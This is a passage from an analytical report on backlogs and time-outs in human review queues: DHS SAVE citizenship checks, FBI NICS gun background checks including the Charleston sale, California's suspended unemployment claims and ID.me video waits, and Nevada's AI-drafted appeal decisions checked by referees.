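In 2022, the manual steps became much slower. *Processing Delays for DHS-SAVE Second and Third-Step Verification* (2022), a notice from the US Education Department's Federal Student Aid office, warned colleges that a response could take three weeks or more instead of the standard three to five business days. The delays affected both the verifiers' research, which the department's system requested automatically, and the document search, which colleges requested. A student who needed both could wait six weeks or longer. The office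 repeated the warning in February 2023 and said that the two departments were changing their systems to improve response times.

The notice also told colleges not to resend a student's record if they searched for the case in SAVE and saw the message "No Cases Found". Resending did not produce a faster answer. It created a second case while USCIS was still processing the first, which added to the queue that was causing the delay. Individual colleges may have thought resending was harmless, especially as they had no other sign that anyone was working on the case.

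In the running example from the first section, the team needs 40 days to clear a backlog of 1,000 cases. If agencies resend one new case in ten, the team receives 110 cases a day instead of 100, its spare capacity falls from 25 cases a day to 15, and the backlog takes 67 days to clear. If they resend one in four, the team has no spare capacity and the backlog never clears. This assumes that a duplicate takes as long to review as the original. A verifier who recognises a duplicate can close it sooner, but still has to open it and find the match.

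Longer waits also tempt more people to resend requests, which lengthens the waits further, so a temporary delay can last well beyond its original cause. Telling users that a case is in the queue and rejecting second requests for the same person would remove much of the temptation and the extra work. A warning like the Education Department's is cheaper, but it works only if thousands of college staff read and follow it.

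### The 2025 overhaul

Until 2025, an agency generally needed an immigration number to run a SAVE check and had to enter cases one at a time. In May 2025, USCIS began accepting bulk uploads and Social Security numbers, which most citizens have. It also dropped its fees for state and local agencies. These changes made SAVE practical for checking whole voter rolls, which the Trump administration encouraged states to do.

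SAVE completed 198.9 million verifications in fiscal 2025, according to Sauer, almost ten times the total for fiscal 2016. By the first half of 2026, it was processing more than a million requests a day.

Most of this growth cannot have reached the verifiers. *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026), a fact sheet from the American Immigration Council, an immigrants' rights group, reports that over 85% of cases get an automated answer. If the remaining 15% of the 2025 total had gone to manual research, verifiers would have received about 30 million cases, 22 times as many as in 2016. The 85% figure comes from a USCIS training video for benefit applicants and probably describes individual applications better than bulk searches.

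The new design also keeps some unresolved cases out of the human queue. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) explains that an agency using the bulk upload gets no prompt for additional verification. If the software cannot return an answer, the agency receives an instruction to resubmit the case with more information. Of the seven new replies for Social Security number searches in USCIS's *Updated Guide to Understanding SAVE Verification Responses* (2025), four are instructions of this kind. Unlike the duplicates of 2022, these resubmissions contain new information and follow a completed first attempt. This reduces the verifiers' work, but the agency has to find the missing number or contact the person. Sauer's filing, from September 2026, instead describes a system that refers a case to an analyst when the automated searches do not confirm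 citizenship. It may describe a different version of the process.

In June 2026, a federal district court in Washington set the overhaul aside, ruling among other things that it broke legal limits on disclosing Social Security records. The government disabled the new features, then restored some of them for four states because of a conflicting order from a court in Florida. In September the Supreme Court allowed the overhauled system to operate again, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

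### Manual response times in 2026

The manual step was again taking about 14 federal working days in early 2026, according to an American Immigration Council fact sheet that cites a USCIS page from March. That is nearly three weeks, about as long as during the 2022 disruption and roughly three to five times the old standard. The fact sheet doesn't give the size of the backlog. If verifiers still received about 5,400 cases per working day, as they did in 2016, the backlog would be about 76,000 cases by Little's law.

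The Washington Times (2026) also reported, from data that USCIS gave Congress, that verifiers' accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025 and that the department had lowered its target from 99% to 97%. USCIS told Congress that it had lost many experienced employees in government buyouts and that cases had become more complex. Both changes could slow reviews as well as cause mistakes. The one-point fall in accuracy doubles the error rate, which at the 2016 workload would mean about 13,500 more wrong answers a year. The accuracy figures cover only manual checks, so they cannot be used to estimate errors among the hundreds of millions of automated ones.

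### Voters whom the system flags

Between May 2025 and the court's ruling in June 2026, SAVE confirmed more than 65 million voters in 26 states as citizens and flagged 28,635, or about one in 2,300, as potential non-citizens, according to Sauer. A flag does not prove that a person is not a citizen. *Unprecedented Expansion of SAVE* (2025), by the immigrants' rights organisation NILC, points out that in early results from Texas and Louisiana, a flag meant only that SAVE could not immediately verify the person.

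An examination of the system found that 22% of those flagged were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5 are* (2026). In Travis County, Texas, 65 of the 97 voters flagged had already proved their citizenship to a state agency, The Washington Times reported. One common cause is that nobody updated the federal record after a child became a citizen through a parent's naturalisation. A verifier who searches the same records may make the same mistake.

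When SAVE cannot confirm citizenship, the state can ask the voter for proof. Election offices and voters must then do the remaining work. State procedures determine what happens if the voter doesn't respond, and someone who misses the letter asking for proof may lose their registration. The district court found that states had already removed citizens from the rolls based on inaccurate information.

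A bill in the U.S. Congress would require human review of contested or negative results, along with measures of accuracy and response time. This would add little to the queue for voter checks, since at the 2016 rate verifiers could research all 28,635 flagged voters in just over five working days. Benefit applicants would wait longer, however, if the voters' cases went first.

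## Background checks for gun sales in the United States

Before handing over a gun, licensed dealers in the United States must run a background check on the buyer through the National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which the FBI has operated since 1998. Like SAVE, NICS matches records and does not use machine learning. It settles about 90% of checks during the dealer's first contact and passes the rest to an examiner. If the dealer has no answer after three business days, federal law allows the sale to go ahead.

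The FBI web page *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS)*, from late 2020, lists 30 states where the FBI handled all the checks and seven where it handled some of them. The other 13 states ran their own checks through NICS.

### From the name search to the examiner

A dealer submits the buyer's details by phone or through a 24-hour website. NICS searches national databases of criminal histories, mental health records and court orders, then returns a result of proceed, deny or delay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Charleston, SC, Mass Shooter Might Have Been Denied a Handgun*. A buyer who has done nothing wrong can still be delayed. According to the Department of Justice, staff review a possible match to determine whether the record belongs to the buyer or to somebody with the same name, and whether it prohibits the purchase.

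The FBI's files often lack the information needed to settle the second point. A record may show an arrest but not whether a court convicted the person. Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, gives the example of a conviction for a minor assault. Federal law bars the buyer from having a gun if the victim was a partner or relative but not if the victim was a stranger, and the record may not state the relationship. The examiner then has to ask a local court or police department for the details and wait for a reply. Giffords cites a GAO finding that, between 2006 and 2015, nearly a third of denials for domestic-violence convictions of this kind took more than three business days.

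Federal offices can be slow too. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the department had failed to send NICS the outcomes of cases, and that its replies to FBI inquiries were late and insufficient. It warned that these failures created a risk of wrongful sales.

If an examiner spends 20 minutes on a case and then waits four days for a court clerk, doubling the number of examiners does not shorten the four-day wait. If the court had reported the verdict promptly, neither the review nor the wait would have been necessary. States that run their own checks also have to wait for outside records. The Oregon State Police must tell a dealer within 30 minutes if they cannot reach a decision, and must estimate when they will. They give the case "pended" status while other agencies look for the records.

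### The FBI's published measures

The FBI's yearly operations reports give four measures that few other review systems publish. System availability is the share of time the NICS computers are working. Answer speed is how long dealers who phone wait for an answer, and the abandonment rate is the share of callers who hang up before getting one. The immediate determination rate is the share of checks that end during the first contact. It was 89.44% in 2019, according to *Fast Facts* (2021), a leaflet from NSSF, the firearm industry's trade association.

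These measures would be the same whether an examiner took two days or two months to finish a delayed check. The number of late checks better reflects delays in the human review queue. In 2019, 261,312 checks still had no answer after three business days.

In 1999, NICS approved about 72% of the FBI's checks within 30 seconds, according to GAO's *Gun Control*. The immediate determination rate of 89% also includes denials and has no 30-second limit, so only part of the increase may be a real improvement.

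NICS accepts electronic requests at night and on weekends, but a review that depends on a missing court record has to wait until the court opens. The law partly allows for this by counting the three-day limit in business days, so the limit usually lasts at least five calendar days when a weekend falls within it.

A computer failure affects buyers differently from a shortage of examiners. The three days run from the moment a dealer starts a check, so a dealer who cannot start one cannot use the time-out, and the default is to hold the sale. In November 2026 the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of the National Crime Information Center, a law enforcement database whose records NICS uses, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). The scope was unclear at the time. Edwards (2026), in *Hackers Target FBI Database Used to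 Vet Gun Buyers*, an article on a gun-rights site, reports that the hack halted gun checks in Washington State.

### How the time-out works

Suppose examiners receive 100 delayed checks a day and can answer 70 of them in time. If every sale had to wait for an answer, the backlog would grow by 30 a day. After 100 days, 3,000 buyers would be waiting, and a new buyer would wait about 43 days. With the time-out, the law doesn't require any buyer to wait past the limit, but 30 sales a day can go ahead without an answer.

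A shortage of reviewers therefore leads to unreviewed sales instead of longer waits. When time runs out under NICS, the sale can go ahead even though the search has found something that needs an explanation, whereas on Meta's ranked route the software's or moderator's original decision took effect. Dealers can still refuse to sell, and Walmart, according to Giffords, sells guns only to buyers who have passed the check.

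The FBI continues to work on late checks after the third day. If it finds that the buyer may legally have a gun, it tells the dealer to proceed. If it finds that a prohibited buyer already has the gun, it refers the case to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), whose agents try to retrieve the weapon. An answer two days earlier could have avoided this extra work.

The FBI's search ends at a second deadline, because rules quoted in the Federal Register (2024) require it to destroy most of its information on an unresolved check within 90 days of the request. Most late checks reach that deadline unresolved. Everytown Research, the research arm of a gun-control group, calculates from FBI reports that the bureau resolved only about a quarter of late checks in time from 2015 to 2019. In 2022, the FBI reported no final result for almost 78% of them, according to Giffords.

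The table shows how many sales the FBI later found had gone to prohibited buyers. The 2010–2014 figure is a yearly average from Everytown, and the 2020 figure comes from Bearing Arms (2023), a gun-rights site. The 2021 figure is the two-year total in NBC News' *The FBI didn’t finish over 1 million gun background checks in time* minus the 2020 figure. The 2022 figure comes from Giffords, and the newest is from *Blumenthal Leads Senate Introduction of "No Check, No Sale" Bill*, a press release from the office of Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal.

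| Year | Sales later found to be prohibited |
|---|---|
| 2010–2014, yearly average | 3,146 |
| 2020 | about 6,300 |
| 2021 | about 5,200 |
| 2022 | 4,112 |
| 2024 | 2,758 |

These are minimum figures because they leave out checks the FBI never finished. In 2020 and 2021, the FBI completed about a quarter of the late checks and found 11,564 prohibited buyers who had obtained guns. If the unfinished checks contained such buyers at the same rate, there were about 35,000 more. The true number could be lower, since missing court records may often concern old arrests that never led to a conviction. The fall since 2020 could mean either that fewer prohibited people bought guns or that the FBI finished fewer late checks.

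### The Charleston sale

On 17 June 2015, a gunman killed nine people at the Emanuel African Methodist Episcopal Church in Charleston, South Carolina. A dealer had sold him the pistol two months earlier, after waiting three business days without receiving a decision from the FBI on his background check.

The dealer requested the check on Dylann Roof on Saturday 11 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI's lapse on Dylann Roof's gun purchase renews calls for stricter controls* (2015). NICS found a recent drug arrest and returned a delay. The examiner needed the police report, which the Columbia police held, but the criminal record named the Lexington County sheriff as the arresting agency. According to Christian Today's *Background check lapse allowed church shooter Dylann Roof to buy gun*, an FBI contact list had gaps, and she wrote to the police in neighbouring West Columbia, who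 had no record of him. The dealer completed the sale on Thursday 16 April.

The sheriff said his office had corrected the mistaken entry two days after the arrest. But the correction never reached the state agency whose records the FBI searches, according to BuzzFeed News' *FBI Director*. ABC7's *FBI* reported that James Comey, then the FBI's director, said the examiner had followed the bureau's protocols and did not know the local geography. Comey ordered a 30-day review, and the Justice Department's inspector general began to examine the three-day period.

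Comey said that the gunman should not have been able to buy the pistol, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*, nobody has definitely determined whether the arrest record would have barred the sale. The case shows that a default sale can go to someone who then commits murder, but not that a completed check would have stopped him.

The case is also a poor example of what a slightly longer limit could do. The check remained open for 67 days before the shooting, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the FBI apparently did not establish the buyer's status in that time. A limit of ten or even 25 business days would have expired before the FBI had an answer, unless someone had used the extra time to contact the Columbia police. A ban on sales without an answer would have kept this dealer from handing over the gun. The delay came from a wrong entry and an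 incomplete contact list, and more examiners would not necessarily have found either problem.

### Late checks during the 2020 surge

Americans applied to buy about 25 million guns or gun permits in 2020, nearly 50% more than the 16.7 million in 2019, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. NBC News found that 1,002,274 of the FBI's checks in 2020 and 2021 took longer than three business days, or about 501,000 a year, nearly twice the number in 2019. These checks made up 4.2% of the total, the highest share since at least 2014.

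Higher demand explains most of the rise in late checks. The 4.2% implies that the FBI handled about 11.9 million checks a year. If its workload grew by 50%, as total applications did, about 3.3% of its checks were late in 2019. At that rate, about 390,000 of the 11.9 million checks would have been late each year. The other 110,000 or so resulted from a higher chance of each check running late.

Examiners seem to have done more work, but not enough to keep up. If NICS continued to delay 10.56% of checks, examiners finished about 760,000 delayed checks a year in time, compared with 580,000 in 2019, so their output rose by about 30% while incoming work rose by 50%. Courts and police departments may also have replied more slowly during the pandemic, so examiners were not necessarily the only bottleneck. Without the time-out, buyers would have faced a growing queue.

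If about 1,030 checks a day went unresolved and each stayed open for 90 days, then by Little's law about 93,000 of them were open on average.

NICS processed 25.05 million checks of all kinds in 2025, down from a record 39.3 million in 2020, according to Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025*. These totals include checks that states run and checks for permits, so they are higher than the number of applications to buy guns. NICS gained a new source of work on 27 November 2026, when dealers could start using it to check their own employees, according to Parsons (2026) in *FBI Finalizes Rule for Gun Shop Employee Background Checks*.

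Background checks can surge in one state even while they fall nationally. Checks in Virginia more than doubled from a year earlier before a ban on assault weapons was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to WRGA's *Virginia gun sales spike ahead of July 1 assault weapons ban* (2026). Curtis (2026) reports in *AAG Harmeet Dhillon Puts the Virginia State Police on Notice* that in late June Harmeet Dhillon, a senior Justice Department official, challenged the Virginia State Police over delayed checks. Even a team at 50% utilisation has no spare capacity when its workload doubles. The surge had a known end date, so temporary staff would have suited it better than permanent staff.

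### Whether to extend the limit

Gun-control groups call the time-out the "Charleston loophole". According to Everytown's *Close the Charleston Loophole*, checks that take more than three business days are four times as likely to end in a denial. Everytown also reports that the FBI and the Justice Department have recommended a longer limit. Blumenthal's Senate bill, the *Background Check Completion Act of 2025*, goes further and would prohibit dealers from selling a gun before the check is complete.

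Some states already have stricter rules. Giffords lists limits of five business days in Virginia, 25 days in Delaware and 30 days in California. Delaware adopted its limit after the Charleston shooting. Colorado, Florida and Utah hold the sale until the check clears, however long that takes.

Opponents see the limit as a protection against the government. In The Shooting Wire's *Sen. Blumenthal’s ‘Background Check Completion Act’ Is a Backdoor Delay-Until-Denied Scheme* (2026), NSSF's general counsel, Lawrence Keane, argues that Congress included the limit so that officials could not block a lawful sale by failing to answer. A buyer can challenge a denial but not a delay, so an endless delay would leave the buyer no remedy. He also objects that the bill would not add records or staff, and that nobody has shown that guns from default sales are more likely to reach criminals.

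Keane's argument about remedies is strong, but one of his figures undermines it. He writes that only 0.7% of delayed checks are never resolved. If the FBI resolved a quarter of the late checks in 2019, about 196,000 would have remained unresolved, or nearly a quarter of all delayed checks. The 0.7% is correct only as a share of roughly 28 million checks, about as many as NICS handles in a year for all purposes. The larger number supports his side, because without the time-out, many of those buyers would have had neither a gun nor an answer when the FBI deleted their cases.

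Fewer background checks might go unfinished if dealers had to wait for the FBI's answer before completing a sale. Buyers would then have a reason to press courts for missing records, and the FBI would face more pressure to finish. Some checks might still go unfinished, because FBI examiners cannot force county clerks to reply.

As with YouTube's removals, the two kinds of error can be weighed against each other. About 4.6% of the late checks that the FBI finished in 2020 and 2021 revealed a sale to a prohibited buyer. If that rate is typical, holding every late sale does less harm on average than letting them all go ahead only if a sale to a prohibited buyer is at least 21 times as harmful as holding up a lawful one. Many people would accept that ratio for a wait of a few weeks, but it is much harder to accept if the lawful buyer may never get an answer.

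A longer limit is a compromise, and its benefit depends on how long delayed checks take. According to Giffords, in a sample of 2,519 default sales to prohibited buyers, the FBI took an average of 25 business days to determine that it should have denied the sale. If the times beyond the third day followed an exponential distribution, a limit of 10 business days would have blocked about a quarter of these sales, and a limit of 20 business days would have blocked just over half. An earlier House bill, from 2019, would have allowed several weeks.

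Another option is to let waiting buyers petition for a decision. A 2025 bill in Congress, H.R. 3868, would set up such a system and require the FBI to publish each year how many petitions it failed to decide in time. This would give lawful buyers some recourse, and the count would measure the part of the queue that the four existing measures miss. Petitions would also add to the examiners' work.

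### Longer checks for buyers under 21

Under the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022, NICS must also contact the state's juvenile justice and mental health record offices and the local police about every buyer aged 18 to 20. If they identify a possibly disqualifying record within three business days, the FBI has up to ten business days from the dealer's first contact to decide whether it bars the sale. After that, the dealer can go ahead without an answer.

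The deferral rule now sends every check on a buyer under 21 to outside offices, even without a match in the databases, so a typical check takes as long as those offices need to reply. NRA-ILA (2024), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that no law-abiding buyer under 21 now gets an instant check. It adds that many of the offices were not set up to answer quickly, and that the federal government cannot compel states to take part. The time limits cap the delay, but published denial counts do not show how much of the allowed time a typical check uses.

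The extra step finds prohibited buyers. The Department of Justice counted more than 500 denials in about the first 200,000 checks after October 2022, or roughly one additional denial for every 400 young buyers who went through the longer check. By September 2024 the number of denials had reached nearly 900, according to Giffords. Most young buyers should wait days at worst. Blumenthal's bill would remove the ten-day limit, according to Keane, leaving no cap on the delay for the few whose records need investigation.

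Some of the offices never reply. In December 2024 the FBI proposed a separate result for these cases, which would tell the dealer that the FBI knows of no prohibition but that at least one agency has not responded or cannot respond. An ordinary approval would not show that the check was incomplete. The FBI would destroy the buyer's identifying details within 24 hours of giving the new result, so a reply that arrived a week later would probably come too late to lead to the gun's retrieval.

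## Unemployment claims held for fraud and identity checks

When an American state suspects fraud in an unemployment claim, it normally pays nothing until the claimant proves their identity, whereas a gun sale can usually go ahead if the check runs late. A slow queue therefore costs unemployment claimants their income. During the Covid-19 pandemic, these holds affected a very large number of people, many of whom had done nothing wrong.

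States run unemployment insurance under federal rules, mainly for people who have lost jobs as employees. In 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary programme for the self-employed that the federal government paid for in full. The programme required less proof of identity and earnings than regular unemployment insurance so that money would go out quickly, and criminals used stolen identities to claim from it on a large scale.

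California's Employment Development Department (EDD) at first tended to pay claims rather than hold them. It suspended some eligibility interviews and, for a time in April 2020, certified claims automatically, according to a letter from the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency (2021). The California State Auditor (2021) found that EDD also removed a safeguard that normally stopped payment on claims with possible identity problems, and then paid $1 billion on questionable claims. By the end of 2020, EDD had shifted towards holding claims.

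### California's suspended claims

Around 1 January 2021, EDD screened nearly 10 million claims and suspended 1.4 million of them as potentially fraudulent. EDD apparently gave claimants no warning and began notifying them only on 6 January, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (2021). The office could not establish what information the screening used. EDD mentioned only "data-driven metrics", so it is unclear whether the software used machine learning.

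EDD sent about 1.1 million of these claimants to ID.me, a private company that checks identities online, according to ABC10. They had 30 days from the date of their notice to verify their identities. EDD had extended the limit from 10 days because of ID.me's long waits, KHSU's *Up to one million unemployment claims could face disqualification, EDD says* (2021) reported. Once ID.me had verified a claimant, EDD's software usually lifted the suspension within two or three days. If the name or date of birth didn't match the claim, a staff member had to review it, which took 7 to 10 days.

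About 600,000 of the 1.1 million suspended claims proved legitimate, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). The software had wrongly stopped payment on about 6% of all the claims screened. These claimants went several weeks without benefits. By 16 February, ID.me had cleared 415,848 people. If that count is comparable with the later figure of 600,000, nearly a third of the legitimate claimants were still unpaid more than six weeks after the suspension.

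Not all of the other 500,000 were criminals. By mid-February, 450,543 of the emails with instructions were still unopened. Both thieves using stolen identities and people who had found work might well have ignored them. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many people who did not respond to identity checks had already used up their benefits, and that others may have given up after failing to get their documents through.

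### Too few people to clear the claims

EDD had 481 people verifying identity documents in February 2021, including 165 borrowed from other work. If all 1.1 million claims had gone to this team, each person would have had nearly 2,300. At the running example's rate of 25 cases a day, the team would have needed more than 90 working days, so EDD could not have checked the claims by hand in a reasonable time.

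California's Employment Development Department (EDD) normally compares a new applicant's details with Social Security and driving-licence records, a rule-based match like the first step of the immigration-status checks. An application could fail the match because it gave a middle initial instead of a full middle name. About 40% of applications went to manual processing, and by September 2020 1.6 million claims were more than three weeks late. EDD stopped taking new claims for two weeks and began using ID.me. The backlog fell to about 500,000 by mid-November, but it was above 800,000 again by 13 January 2021. In at least half of these cases EDD was waiting for information from the claimant, so extra reviewers alone could not have cleared them.

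Claimants who did not understand what EDD wanted had little chance of asking. At the start of the surge, its call centre answered less than 1% of calls, according to the California State Auditor (2021). More than 1% of callers may have got through eventually by ringing again, but someone with a 1% chance on each call would need 69 attempts for an even chance of reaching anybody. EDD quadrupled the available staff to more than 5,600, but this raised the share of answered calls only marginally. New staff needed nine months of training before they could answer every kind of question, LAist reported. As a result, many answered calls did not resolve the caller's question.

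A team appointed by the governor also found an average of 450 pounds of unopened mail in each EDD field office. Yet EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims during the pandemic, about one in four, almost always because it had not received or processed identity documents in time. Refusal was the default outcome when the time-out expired, which could happen while the claimant's documents were in an EDD office. Only about 200,000 people appealed, and 78% of them won. As with YouTube's removals, that rate cannot be applied to the cases that nobody appealed.

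EDD's published figures concealed most of these refusals. A new law required it to report weekly how many workers it had found ineligible, but its total of 705,000 up to June 2021 left out people it had refused on procedural grounds. The refusals also made its backlog look smaller, because disqualified claims were no longer open.

### ID.me's video queue

ID.me uses exception review. The applicant uploads an identity document and a selfie, and facial-recognition software, a form of machine learning, compares the two faces. The company also checks financial and telephone records. According to ID.me (2022), 85% to 90% of users pass within minutes. The others join a video call with an employee, called a Trusted Referee, and hold up their documents. Only a referee can refuse an applicant, so a failed face match alone cannot lead to a refusal.

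The company verified nearly 10 million people for unemployment benefits between March 2020 and February 2022. If 10% to 15% of them needed a call, its referees handled 1 million to 1.5 million calls that ended in verification, plus calls with people they turned down.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated the waits and found that in April 2021 the average wait for a video call was four hours or more in 14 of the 21 states with figures (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait*, 2022). The table gives average waits in minutes for ten states, from ID.me records that the subcommittee released. A dash means there is no figure for that month.

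| State | Jan 2021 | Feb 2021 | Apr 2021 | Jul 2021 | Jan 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 252 | 48 | 281 | 3 | 120 |
| Texas | 176 | 39 | 253 | 3 | 99 |
| Florida | 134 | 25 | 249 | 2 | 93 |
| Pennsylvania | 137 | 30 | 240 | 4 | 89 |
| Montana | 177 | 42 | 275 | 3 | 106 |
| Washington | 260 | 48 | 343 | 2 | 104 |
| North Dakota | 174 | 40 | 575 | 3 | 89 |
| New Jersey | – | – | 6 | 3 | 95 |
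| South Carolina | – | – | 46 | 2 | 4 |
| Mississippi | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |

ID.me measured these waits from when a user had uploaded all the necessary documents to when a referee answered. The figures so leave out the time spent finding documents, and probably everyone who gave up before a referee answered. Because they are averages, they also don't show how long the longest waits were.

A few hours in a video queue cannot explain several weeks without money. In California, a wait of 281 minutes plus three days for EDD to lift the suspension would come to less than a week. The rest of the delay must have come from late or unread notices, missing documents, failed attempts and manual exceptions. Texas said that 85% of claims passed automatically and that it paid these within four weeks. Claims that needed a video call could take longer, and some applicants struggled for up to eight weeks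 to get paid, according to Frank on Fraud's *States Struggle With Backlogs From Fraud Checks*.

A four-hour wait was harder on some applicants than on others. Everyone had to stay connected and could lose their place if the connection dropped. About 15% of American adults had no smartphone in 2021 and 23% had no computer, so some people depended on shared machines in libraries. ID.me had removed the option of booking an appointment because it was "hindering efficiency". Referees can sit idle when someone misses an appointment, and a long queue prevents this. ID.me therefore gained efficiency partly by making applicants wait.

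The committees' findings don't include the total number of ID.me referees at the peak. The company's chief executive, Blake Hall, said it was hiring 40 to 50 video staff a week, according to Denver7's *Some Coloradans see long wait times for issues with ID verification process*. By mid-February, 558,000 of California's suspended claimants had started the verification process. If 10% to 15% of them needed a call, there would have been 56,000 to 84,000 calls. One week's hires, taken as 45 referees handling 25 calls a day each, would have needed 50 to 74 working days to complete them. Hiring at this pace could keep up with a steady rise in demand, but it was too slow for a state that sent a million people at once.

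### One queue for many states

At least 25 state agencies had contracts with ID.me. Sharing reviewers normally shortens waits, but it helps less when demand rises everywhere at once. In 2020 and 2021, the states using ID.me had the same recession, the same federal programme and many of the same criminal gangs.

The waits rose about sixfold in California, Texas and Montana between February and April 2021, and by July they were down to three minutes in all three states. Local layoffs are unlikely to have followed such a similar course in states so different in size. The surge also affected people whom the Department of Veterans Affairs had sent to ID.me, whose average wait rose from 4 minutes in the third quarter of 2020 to 81 in the fourth.

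California's mass suspension probably lengthened the queue for everyone. Hall said that Arizona and California had sent hundreds of thousands of claimants for identity checks in December and January. In January, average waits rose in Texas, Pennsylvania, Georgia and Washington as well as in California. A claimant in Washington could therefore wait longer because of a decision that California did not have to coordinate with Washington officials.

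Hall argued that the waits were "not a function of ID.me's capacity" but of states' choice to send all their applicants at once, as quoted in Notes on the Crises' *ID.ME Says There Has Been Massive Unemployment Benefits Fraud*. Waits depend on both, but he was right that the states controlled the timing. These claims were already on file, so a state could have sent them to ID.me in small groups. This would have helped claimants only if the state had kept paying them until their turn came. California had stopped the payments first, so sending notices more slowly would have left some people unpaid for longer before they learned what to do.

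The company called the delays "short-lived and temporary and caused by historic fraud", according to Insurance Journal (2022). Its target was a wait of 30 minutes to two hours, but the average monthly wait in California exceeded two hours in five of the seven months from November 2020 to May 2021.

Waits in the video queue varied by state. The committees attributed New Jersey's six-minute average in April 2021 to a second contractor that checked identities in person. They called that average the shortest of any state, but ID.me's records show a one-minute wait in Mississippi that month. In January 2022 New Jersey's average was 95 minutes, even though the state was by then offering in-person appointments through ID.me. Waits in Mississippi and South Carolina were still only three or four minutes. Those two states may have had priority, separate referees or an easier mix of applicants. Offering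 another way to verify identity is still a sensible precaution, but New Jersey is weak evidence of how much it shortens the video queue.

ID.me says it never meant to be the only way to prove an identity and that it urged agencies to offer help by mail, by telephone and in person. In California, claimants who tried mail or telephone faced unopened mail and unanswered calls. Agencies paid ID.me for each successful verification and nothing for a refusal. This gave the company a reason to get legitimate users through, but it earned the same amount whether a verification took five minutes or five hours.

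### The fraud the checks were meant to stop

By January 2021, California had paid out $114 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic. FOX 11's *More than 800K California EDD claims paid out more than 21 days* reported that officials had confirmed $11.4 billion of that as fraudulent and considered nearly $20 billion more suspicious. The administration later put total fraud at about $20 billion, 94% of it from the temporary federal programmes.

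National estimates vary far more. Hall claimed in June 2021 that the country had lost more than $400 billion, but ID.me could not tell the committees how it had calculated that figure. The Labor Department's inspector general identified $45.7 billion in potential fraud from claims data, and separately estimated at least $163 billion in improper payments, which include both fraud and honest mistakes.

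Fraud also made the human queue longer. Hall said about half of the backlogged claims that reached ID.me were fraudulent. An impostor whose face does not match the document can still ask for a video call, which takes a referee's time. Attackers can therefore delay legitimate applicants even when every false claim fails.

The number of false claims the checks stopped is hard to establish. The California Employment Development Department (EDD) told the California State Auditor that its manual identity checks had stopped 1.6 million fraudulent claims before payment. Some of those may have been legitimate claims from people who did not respond, since EDD treated a failure to respond as a sign of fraud in its later loss estimates. The auditor also found that EDD did not measure whether its fraud tools worked.

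The share of claimants suspected of fraud who later proved their identity roughly indicates how accurate the screening rule was. The Florida and Georgia figures come from ID.me, and the California figures come from the state agency and the Legislative Analyst's Office.

| Group under suspicion | Size | Later verified |
|---|---|---|
| Florida claims, July 2020 | 52,000 | 22% |
| Georgia claims, from August 2020 | 78,000 | about 18% |
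| California benefit cards frozen by Bank of America | 350,000 | 5% by February 2021 |
| California claims sent to ID.me, 2021 | 1.1 million | 55% |

These shares are minimums, because some genuine claimants never completed the check. Still, stopping payment first is much easier to defend when one suspect in twenty is legitimate than when more than half are. ID.me could also work quickly when the numbers were small. Florida's 52,000 suspects had been waiting for manual review, and the state processed those who verified through ID.me within 24 hours.

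### Paying or withholding during the check

Legitimate claimants may eventually receive benefits for the missing weeks, but too late to pay rent that was due in the meantime. One San Diego woman told a television station that an identity check had frozen her account for five months while her car payments continued. Claimants who missed the deadline or gave up could lose the money altogether.

In January 2021 the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that EDD could have warned claimants and given them three weeks to verify before it stopped payment. Everyone on unemployment benefits was then due a federal supplement of $300 a week. Over three weeks, the 600,000 legitimate claimants would have received $540 million in supplements on time. EDD would also have paid up to $450 million in supplements to the other 500,000 claimants, some or all of it on fraudulent claims.

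That is a possible loss of about $750 for each legitimate claimant spared three weeks without income, not counting the basic benefit. The loss would have been smaller if some of the 500,000 were genuine. For the frozen bank cards, the same calculation gives nearly $19,000 per verified holder, because there were 21 unverified holders for each verified one. A grace period is therefore reasonable if a screening rule often flags honest people, but very expensive if it rarely does. EDD could not have known in advance how often its rule flagged honest people, but it could have found out by testing the rule on a few thousand claims before suspending more than a million.

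In 2022 the Legislative Analyst's Office advised lawmakers to reject tens of millions of dollars in new spending on fraud prevention, arguing that the tools made it harder for legitimate claimants to get paid. EDD's director, Nancy Farias, replied that stopping the measures would be a mistake and that people were underestimating identity theft, according to 23ABC's *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny*.

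### AI-drafted appeals in Nevada

If a state denies a claim, the claimant can appeal, which puts the case in another queue for human review. In Nevada, a state appeals referee holds a hearing and writes a decision. More than 40,000 appeals were waiting when Christopher Sewell took over the state's employment department in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

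The department hired Google to build a generative AI system that drafts the decision. The software receives the hearing transcript and the evidence, searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and recommends a ruling. The system uses full review, so the referee checks the facts and legal references in every draft before signing or revising it. If the referee disagrees with the recommendation, the department investigates why.

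Officials have given several different figures for the time saved. The table lists figures from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* and *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, and from Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

| When officials spoke | Writing a decision without AI | AI draft | Human check |
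|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 3 hours on average | 5 minutes | not given |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

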